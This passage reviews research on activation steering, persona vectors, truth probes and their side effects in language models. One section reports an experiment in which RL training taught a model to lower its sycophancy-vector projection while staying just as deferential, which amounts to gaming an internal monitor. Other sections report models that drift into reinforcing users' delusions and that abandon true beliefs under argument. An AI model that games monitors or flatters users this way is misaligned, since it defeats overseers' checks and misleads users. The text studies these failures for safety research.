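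The kind of text used to compute a vector mattered less. For the evil persona, vectors computed from character descriptions, dialogues and stories each raised evil behavior in all three kinds of text, although one of the nine effects was not statistically significant.

Vectors can also transfer between related fine-tuned models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports using a persona vector from a related variant of the model to recover a direction that the standard procedure could not extract. The paper leaves open whether the overall arrangement of traits stays the same after fine-tuning.

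### Predicting a shift and preventing one

Chen and colleagues found that when fine-tuning makes a model more sycophantic, its activations also move along the sycophancy vector. They measured this shift by projecting the activations onto the vector, scaled to length 1. A developer could compare projections before and after fine-tuning to check for an unwanted change.

To prevent the change, they also proposed preventive steering, which adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. Suppose a model scores 2 along the sycophancy vector, and the training text is easiest to predict at a score of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce a score of about 10. If the developer adds 8 during training, the activations already score 10, so training has little reason to change the weights. When the developer removes the vector, the model scores 2 again. If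 the developer added only 5, the weights would change to make up the other 3, and the finished model would score 5.

This reasoning assumes that training can produce the trait only along that one direction. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that expressed sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait expression, as scored by a judge model, from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much trait expression remained with the strongest preventive steering they tried.

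| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Only Llama's sycophancy fell back into the range of the original models. In the other cases, training must have built much of the trait into the weights in a form that the added vector did not replace. The choice of layer may be part of the reason in Qwen2.5-14B, because Tang and colleagues estimated it from the smaller Qwen model without testing other layers.

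The hallucination vector had a larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests on one benchmark succeeded 72.3% of the time without steering and 4.4% of the time with the strongest steering. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that preventive steering counteracted this. The vector might largely represent answering rather than declining, which would fit Ferrando and colleagues' finding that features for unknown names can trigger refusals. Steering with the sycophancy vector changed safety scores less, and in every model the scores on at least two of the three benchmarks moved in opposite directions. Each result comes from a single training run.

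### When the vector and the judge disagree

Chen and colleagues tested their vectors in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to score well without changing in the way the developer wants. In a small experiment at Stanford, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions in which the user always named the wrong answer. A correct reply earned 1 point, minus up to 1 point for deference, as rated by a judge model.

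On 200 new questions, the judge's deference rating fell by 4.4 points out of 100 in one training run and 7.5 in another. The projection onto the sycophancy vector rose by 0.29 and 0.22, when it should have fallen too. Both increases were statistically significant but small, about a tenth of the standard deviation between replies.

Nearly all of the rise came from the wording of the replies. The projection rose by about the same amount (0.32) when the original model processed the replies from the first run, so training changed what the model wrote much more than how it represented a given text. The judge and the vector may also have measured different things. The vector came from instructions to flatter and validate the user as well as agree, while the judge rated only deference to the user's answer. A reply that warmly acknowledges the user's view and then rejects it could score low with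 the judge and high on the vector.

The two measures still diverged after the projection was added to the penalty. The projection fell by 2.76, more than a standard deviation, while the judge's rating did not change significantly and accuracy stayed almost the same. The projection penalty had no upper limit and dominated the reward. This part of the experiment used one training run and one weighting of the penalties, and the whole study covers one model, one trait and one task. The result shows that a model can learn to lower its projection without becoming less deferential, but not how often this happens.

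### Warmth, accuracy and agreement

Training for a social trait can also change an epistemic one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on these rewrites, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

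The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In a separate comparison, the gap was 6.8 points on plain questions, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. More than half of the extra errors therefore didn't depend on the user stating a false belief. The roughly 4 points that the false belief added are a better measure of how much warmth increased deference than the full gap.

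Fine-tuning in general does not explain the result. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models had error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than the originals. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and four of the five kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

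The link between warmth and sycophancy is partly built into the training data, because the researchers' definition of warmth included validating language. They compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that the content was the same, but they could have missed small shifts in emphasis. They tested only false beliefs, so their results can't separate worse discrimination between true and false beliefs from a lower threshold for agreeing. The study did not examine activations, so warmth and agreement could share a direction, or the training could have changed each separately.

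Deliberate efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often have the opposite problem, changing their behavior only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic has found that demonstrations of good behavior are often not enough. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or training it on richer descriptions of its character, worked better.

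Those results concern ethical behavior, but the same difficulty could arise with credulity. A model trained on examples of correcting users' mistakes might still believe whatever a document says. The effects of warmth training may have spread more easily because the rewritten replies covered factual, creative, technical and other kinds of requests.

### The default character and how a model leaves it

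Even without further training, a model can act out of character in the middle of a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies per role. A judge model identified the replies that expressed the role, and the role vector is the average activation over those replies. The Skeptic vector that Kelkar and colleagues used is of this type.

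The assistant axis runs from the average of the role vectors *r* to the model's average activation when it answers as itself:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i$$

*R* is the number of roles the model fully played. Consultants and reviewers are toward the assistant end, and ghosts and bards are toward the opposite end.

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Position on the axis therefore looks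 more like a momentary state that follows the user than a gradual or lasting change, although users' messages also depend on what came before.

Models farther from the assistant end of the axis gave more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default but gives little information about how the model has changed, so it could have become more credulous or less. The best evidence that drift is connected to credulity comes from case studies, some of which show a drifting model reinforcing a user's delusions.

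To keep models near their default, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If the score along the axis (scaled to length 1) falls below a minimum τ, the method raises it to τ:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

With a minimum of τ = 5, an activation that scores 2 moves up to 5 and one that scores 8 stays as it is, whereas ordinary steering would push both. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role, without lowering overall performance on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using the same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones. Capping only holds a model to its default character, so it can't remove credulity that is part of that character.

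### What a model represents as true during a conversation

A conversation can change which answers a model represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions followed by either answer and trained a probe to tell from the activation at "Yes" or "No" whether the answer was factual. Their measure adds up, over all questions *q*, the difference between the probe's scores φ for the right and wrong answers:

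$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\varphi(q, \text{right}) - \varphi(q, \text{wrong})\big]$$

A positive margin means that right answers generally look more factual to the probe than wrong ones, and a negative margin means the reverse.

The first probe's margin became negative when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The probe had apparently learned which answer the situation called for, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a better one on data that also included opposite-day examples.

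They then inserted existing conversations into the prompt as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

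The direction seems to have kept its meaning while the model reassigned particular claims, since a reversal in meaning would have flipped the science questions too. That meaning may be closer to "true according to the current speaker" than to "true". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role cued by the conversation, and a science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. They also found that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A vector that a developer tested only on opening questions may therefore have a different effect later.

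### Core beliefs under sustained argument

Some beliefs should be harder to shift than others. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models protect beliefs that much else depends on, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that evolution is true. Some prompts appealed to friendship and trust, and others argued that a model can't really know anything because it only reproduces its training data. None of the prompts gave evidence against the beliefs themselves.

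In tests of eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, every model eventually gave up claims it had at first firmly defended. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted appeals to friendship but gave in to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, then applied that concession to the claim itself.

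The criterion for giving in was lenient. Each conversation had 20 turns, the researchers ran it five times, and they counted a model as giving in at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving in at each turn of each run. If the hundred opportunities were independent, the chance that it would give in at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Turns in one conversation aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a model that nearly always holds firm could still fail this test. The test also counted suspending judgment as giving in. A model that says it can't be certain of anything, including the Moon landings, has made a smaller mistake than one that calls them fake.

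Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the models did not protect these beliefs under every challenge. They acknowledge that a model might have been accommodating the user without saying so, and they did not test the same arguments on people. They also don't show that models give up central beliefs as easily as peripheral ones. Showing that would require running the same conversations on isolated facts that the models hold with equal confidence. Repeating Lampinen and colleagues' measurements when a model gives in could show whether its representation of the claim also changes, or only its answer.

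## Whether steering makes answers more truthful, and what it costs

A model that keeps its answers under pressure gives more true answers only if its original answers were true. Truthfulness here means the share of questions to which a model gives a true answer. It differs from honesty, which is saying what one believes, because a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is honest but wrong. It also differs from caution, which is readiness to decline. A model that always declines says nothing false, but its answers aren't informative, meaning they don't tell users what they wanted to know. The table shows how four imaginary models might handle 100 questions.

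| | True answers | False answers | Declined | Replies without a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Declines 40 questions at random | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70% |
| Answers more accurately | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The model that declines at random does better in the last column than the more accurate model, although it gives fewer than half as many true answers.

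### Inference-time intervention

The founding experiment in steering for truthfulness is Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), *Inference-Time Intervention*. It changes the outputs of a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Miao and colleagues, who later used the method for comparison, describe it in four steps:

1. Record the output of every attention head at the last token of truthful and untruthful answers, for example from TruthfulQA.
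2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and keep the heads whose probes do best on validation data.
3. For each of these heads, compute the difference in means between truthful and untruthful answers, and scale it to length 1.
4. While the model runs, add this direction to the head's output, multiplied by a strength α.

Li and colleagues used steering to raise the TruthfulQA truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. But they found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so stronger steering can raise the score by making the model evasive. Researchers therefore have to score informativeness as well, and choose a steering strength that balances the two.

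TruthfulQA is also a narrow measure of truthfulness, because it is built around common misconceptions. Later results suggest the gain is much smaller on other tasks. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, applied inference-time intervention to three models on four reasoning benchmarks. Across the twelve model-benchmark pairs, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +3.5 percentage points, with an average of +0.9. This doesn't refute the original result, because reasoning problems demand different abilities from questions about misconceptions.

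### CORAL: correcting answers with a probe

Most truthfulness vectors come from examples of truthful and untruthful text. CORAL, the method of Miao and colleagues, instead trains a probe to predict how wrong the model's own probabilities are. For each option *j* in a multiple-choice question, the error is

$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

where *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gives the option, and *y*ⱼ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. The probe, a small neural network, reads the activations for each candidate answer and estimates this error. CORAL shifts the estimates so that they add up to zero, adds them to the model's probabilities, sets any negative results to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

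Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the probe estimates errors of −20, +30, −5 and −5 points. Adding these gives 30%, 60%, 10% and 0%, so the answer changes from the first option to the second. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but their formula changes only the options' probabilities, not the model's activations. CORAL therefore shows what a probe can extract from a model, not what happens when the activations are moved along a direction.

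The CORAL experiments used chat versions of Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, each with 7 billion weights. One probe was trained on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and another on 8,400 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The transfer test applied the first probe to four other benchmarks without retraining it. The baseline is the same model with a few worked examples in the prompt. The figures are averages over the three models.

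| Benchmark | Used to train the probe? | Baseline accuracy | CORAL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | yes | 58.5% | 73.0% |
| MMLU | yes | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | yes | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | no | 49.4% | 63.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | no | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | no | 78.4% | 81.9% |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | no | 47.2% | 49.1% |

Miao and colleagues report an average improvement of 14% on the four transfer benchmarks. That figure is relative, and the average absolute gain is 7.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and transfer benchmark, and calibration error fell in all twelve, by about half on average. These gains can't come from declining to answer, because the model has to choose an option every time.

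The gains were very uneven, with the two science benchmarks accounting for more than four-fifths of the total improvement in transfer. One possible reason is that the baseline depends partly on how the answers are worded, which may also have inflated the gain Armstrong and colleagues reported on ARC-Challenge. The small gain in mathematics fits this explanation, since a probe can correct for wording but can't do a calculation the model hasn't done.

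CORAL also scored higher than inference-time intervention, but the published figures for that comparison look odd. In all three models, the accuracy listed for inference-time intervention is 91.63% of the baseline accuracy on HellaSwag, 96.21% on MMLU and 61.38% on Math-MC. Three separately measured models are unlikely to produce the same ratios to four digits, so the comparison is unreliable until somebody explains the figures or repeats the measurements.

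Information about correctness seems to be spread thinly through DeepSeek, which makes it hard to improve the model's answers by adjusting a few components. Miao and colleagues trained a probe on each of its 960 attention heads to predict the error *r*. The best head explained 8.5% of the variation, and the top 48 heads together held only 15.8% of the total signal. Single features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Switching off 300 such features one at a time changed calibration error by about 0.01 percentage points on average, and steering with the 128 most helpful features slightly lowered accuracy.

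CORAL needs labeled questions and a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to answers that a model writes itself. Armstrong and colleagues found that their correctness direction stopped helping with such answers.

### Steering toward confidence

A method published in September 2026 does change activations while the model writes. USteer, from Liu and colleagues, pushes activations toward whatever makes the model more confident, and needs no labeled examples. At each of several upper layers, it uses the model's final output step to find the token that the model currently favors. It then measures how closely the normalized activation *z* points toward that token's output vector *w*:

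$$g(z) = \frac{(w \cdot z)^2}{|z|^2}$$

Finally, it moves the layer's activation *x* one step in the direction that raises this score fastest:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x g}{|\nabla_x g|}$$

Unlike a fixed steering vector, the direction is different for every token and layer. The method can change answers because the top-ranked token at an earlier layer may differ from the final one, and because the push changes what later layers compute. Pushing only the last activation toward its top-ranked token would rarely change the answer, because that token was already the most likely output.

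The table shows accuracy before and after steering on two benchmarks of everyday reasoning and two of mathematics.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 54.1 | 58.5 → 63.3 | 34.2 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7 → 79.2 | 68.6 → 70.7 | 79.9 → 81.0 | 54.7 → 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.4 → 85.3 | 72.5 → 75.6 | 91.5 → 91.7 | 75.2 → 77.2 |
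| Qwen3-32B | 86.5 → 86.9 | 78.6 → 79.0 | 94.5 → 95.0 | 77.2 → 77.2 |

Accuracy rose in 15 of 16 cases and never fell, but many of the gains are tiny. Qwen3-32B's gain on StrategyQA is one question out of 229, and Qwen2.5-3B's gain on AQuA is one out of 254. Liu and colleagues say their confidence intervals are too wide for firm conclusions about these results. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive than any single gain, although the researchers chose steering strengths separately for different models and benchmarks, which favors the method.

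Stronger evidence comes from running Llama-3.2-1B on the CommonsenseQA test five times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. At the highest level of randomness, steering raised accuracy from 45.4% to 48.8%, with margins of error below half a point. Those margins cover variation between runs on the same questions, so they don't show how large the gain would be on new ones.

Steering helped most on questions where Llama was unsure. Pooled over the four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 14.4 points on the least confident 5% of questions, 6.7 points on the least confident quarter, and 2.6 points overall. The other three-quarters therefore gained about 1.2 points on average. One question was why somebody who wanted a kitten and a puppy got only the puppy. Steering changed Llama's answer from "kennel", apparently chosen because of its association with pets, to "one choice for pet".

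But when the model is confidently wrong, pushing it toward confidence can reinforce the error. The method is therefore better suited to hesitation in reasoning than to the confident misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets. Steering also raised the average probability of the tokens the model chose, from 0.675 to 0.719 at the highest level of randomness. Unless someone recalibrated these probabilities, a user who relied on them would see more confidence in both right and wrong answers.

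### Lost accuracy and coherence

Steering that produces more true answers of one kind can also lower general accuracy, make text incoherent, make replies less informative, or change unrelated behavior. Inference-time intervention made replies less informative, and Ji and colleagues' method similarly reduced confident errors partly by making Llama refuse more often. Buchan found that a skeptical vector can also make a model reject true claims.

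Steering can lower general accuracy even when the vector is unrelated to knowledge. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, found that subtracting one while the model ran could lower its MMLU score. In Raj's experiments, steering strengths that had passed three other benchmarks still lowered scores on mathematical word problems by 10 points.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) examines how these losses depend on the steering method in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In its honesty test, the prompt gives the model a role and a past failure, such as overlooking a security flaw in a code review, and tells it to deflect when the affected user asks about it. A judge model scores the replies from 0 to 100 for honesty and for coherence.

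They compared a fixed vector with a selective method that steers only tokens scoring below a boundary *m* along the honesty direction *v*:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - h \cdot v)\,v \quad \text{if } h \cdot v < m$$

With *m* = 4 and α = 1, a token that scores 1 moves to 7, its mirror image across the boundary. A token that scores 3.9 moves to 4.1, and one that scores 6 stays where it is. A fixed vector would move all three by the same amount.

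At the best layers in Llama, every method raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 while coherence stayed at 87 to 89. But the fixed vector lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks even at its selected strength, and the scores collapsed at higher strengths. It also produced the most repetition in long conversations. The mirror method preserved capabilities best and produced the least repetition.

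Selective steering can still reduce a model's capability if the boundary is in the wrong place. Another of their methods moves every low-scoring token to one target value, and Llama lost capability when they used it to steer for honesty. Ordinary text such as exam questions scored near or below the boundary, so the method treated much of it as dishonest.

On MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, the mirror method raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 75.5%, and the target method raised it to 81.2%. The steered model's statements matched its beliefs more often, but those beliefs were not necessarily more accurate.

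Other researchers have tried to limit the damage by steering less often or along safer directions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering briefly, sometimes on one token, often achieves much of the effect of steering throughout a reply and better preserves general capabilities. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses how a model's activations vary to estimate which directions are harmful to disturb, and keeps the intervention away from them.

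### Changes in other behaviors

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of side effects. It covers 67 behaviors, from conciseness to disclosing uncertainty, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior and steered at five strengths that kept the text fluent. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. The prompts covered six kinds of situation, because a side effect can show only where the behavior has a chance to occur.

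Steering one behavior significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behavior steered. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. A vector meant to make a model more careful might therefore mainly make its replies more elaborate.

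Some pairs of traits affected each other in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever trait is steered. In these models, cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best related measure explained 23%.

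Ong and colleagues did better by separating the direction that produces a behavior from the one that detects it. They predict the effect of steering behavior *i* on behavior *j* as

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the steering vector for behavior *i*, *r*ⱼ is a probe for behavior *j* at a later layer, and *W* is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer affects the later one. In a simple example, *W* is the identity matrix, so it leaves the change as it is. Thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and disclosure of uncertainty has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own behavior by 1, but steering toward thoroughness also raises disclosure by 0.5, while steering toward disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5.

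The researchers fitted *W* and the probes to ordinary, unsteered replies. Among the side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction of change right in 68% to 78% of cases, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of a change, so it can help developers decide what to test but can't replace testing. The survey's main weakness is its reliance on a judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviors.

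Vectors built for harmless traits can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so developers should test refusals directly even when a vector seems unrelated to safety.

### What a test that finds no loss can show

A small test can easily miss a substantial drop in accuracy, so finding no significant drop does not show that steering is safe. Kumar and Chopra detected no loss after removing their authority direction, but their intervals still allowed losses of up to roughly 6 to 14 points. In Qwen3.5, for example, mathematical accuracy fell by 4 points, with an interval from −13.6 to +5.7.

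The width of these intervals follows from the number of questions. If a model is right about 60% of the time before and after steering, and the two scores come from separate samples of *n* questions, the margin of error for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

The general-knowledge test had 300 questions, which gives a margin of error of 7.8 points on the measured change in accuracy. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 points would take about 4,600 questions, even if the measured change were zero.

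Researchers can do much better with the same questions by comparing answers one by one. Most questions have the same outcome with and without steering, so only the ones that change add to the uncertainty. If *b* answers go from right to wrong and a similar number *c* go from wrong to right, the margin is approximately

$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

If 12 of 300 answers change from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, a paired analysis has a margin of error of 3.2 points, compared with 7.8 when the answers are treated as separate samples. At the same rate of change, ruling out a 2-point loss would take about 770 questions. Kumar and Chopra's intervals are about as wide as the formula for separate samples predicts, so a paired analysis of the same answers might narrow them considerably.

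A useful test therefore starts by setting the largest loss a developer would accept, and steering passes only if the whole interval of estimated losses is below that limit. Adding more questions doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, and those models mostly kept their scores on general knowledge but made more errors in conversation.

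### Prompting, fine-tuning and the reliability of steering

Simpler methods can also work better than editing activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters toward chosen concepts. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning and then the existing methods that edit activations. Directions computed from differences in mean activations were among the best at detecting concepts, so a direction can again be better for detecting a concept than for steering a model toward it.

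Sparse autoencoders did badly in that comparison, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute this partly to how Wu and colleagues chose the features. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labeled features with supervision, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark. This did not overturn the finding that prompting works better than steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found prompting better overall and more stable, although steering matched or beat it for the broadest descriptions of a behavior. Steering was much less reliable for more specific descriptions.

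One way to narrow the gap is to train small interventions that reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this, with a different strength for each token. The best versions compared well with other steering methods, particularly when the researchers counted only coherent text.

These comparisons mostly concern traits, styles and topics. Truthfulness may be different, because telling a model to be right doesn't give it the right answer. In experiments by Genadi and colleagues, steering attention heads protected correct answers better than an instruction to stay truthful did. A different prompt might have worked better, so this is only weak evidence that steering has an advantage.

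The usefulness of steering also depends on who controls the prompt. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty test, the prompt told the model to deceive, and a developer who can't change that prompt may still be able to change the activations. In ordinary use, a developer who controls the prompt can try an instruction first, with almost no effort.

Steering is also less predictable than prompting. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering vectors can generalize unreliably across prompts, and the problem persists. Of the 67 behaviors that Ong and colleagues tried to steer, between 15 and 20 failed their validation test, depending on the model. Success depends partly on the activations used to build the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only these activations, keeping the intervention the same, and found that how often steering succeeded changed substantially. The activations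 that worked best came from the point where the model was about to produce the behavior, rather than from text that already displayed it. Successful vectors may therefore represent a momentary state, such as being about to agree, more than a lasting tendency.

Developers can use prompting and steering together. CORAL and USteer both improved on baselines that already had worked examples in the prompt, so steering added to what prompting had achieved.
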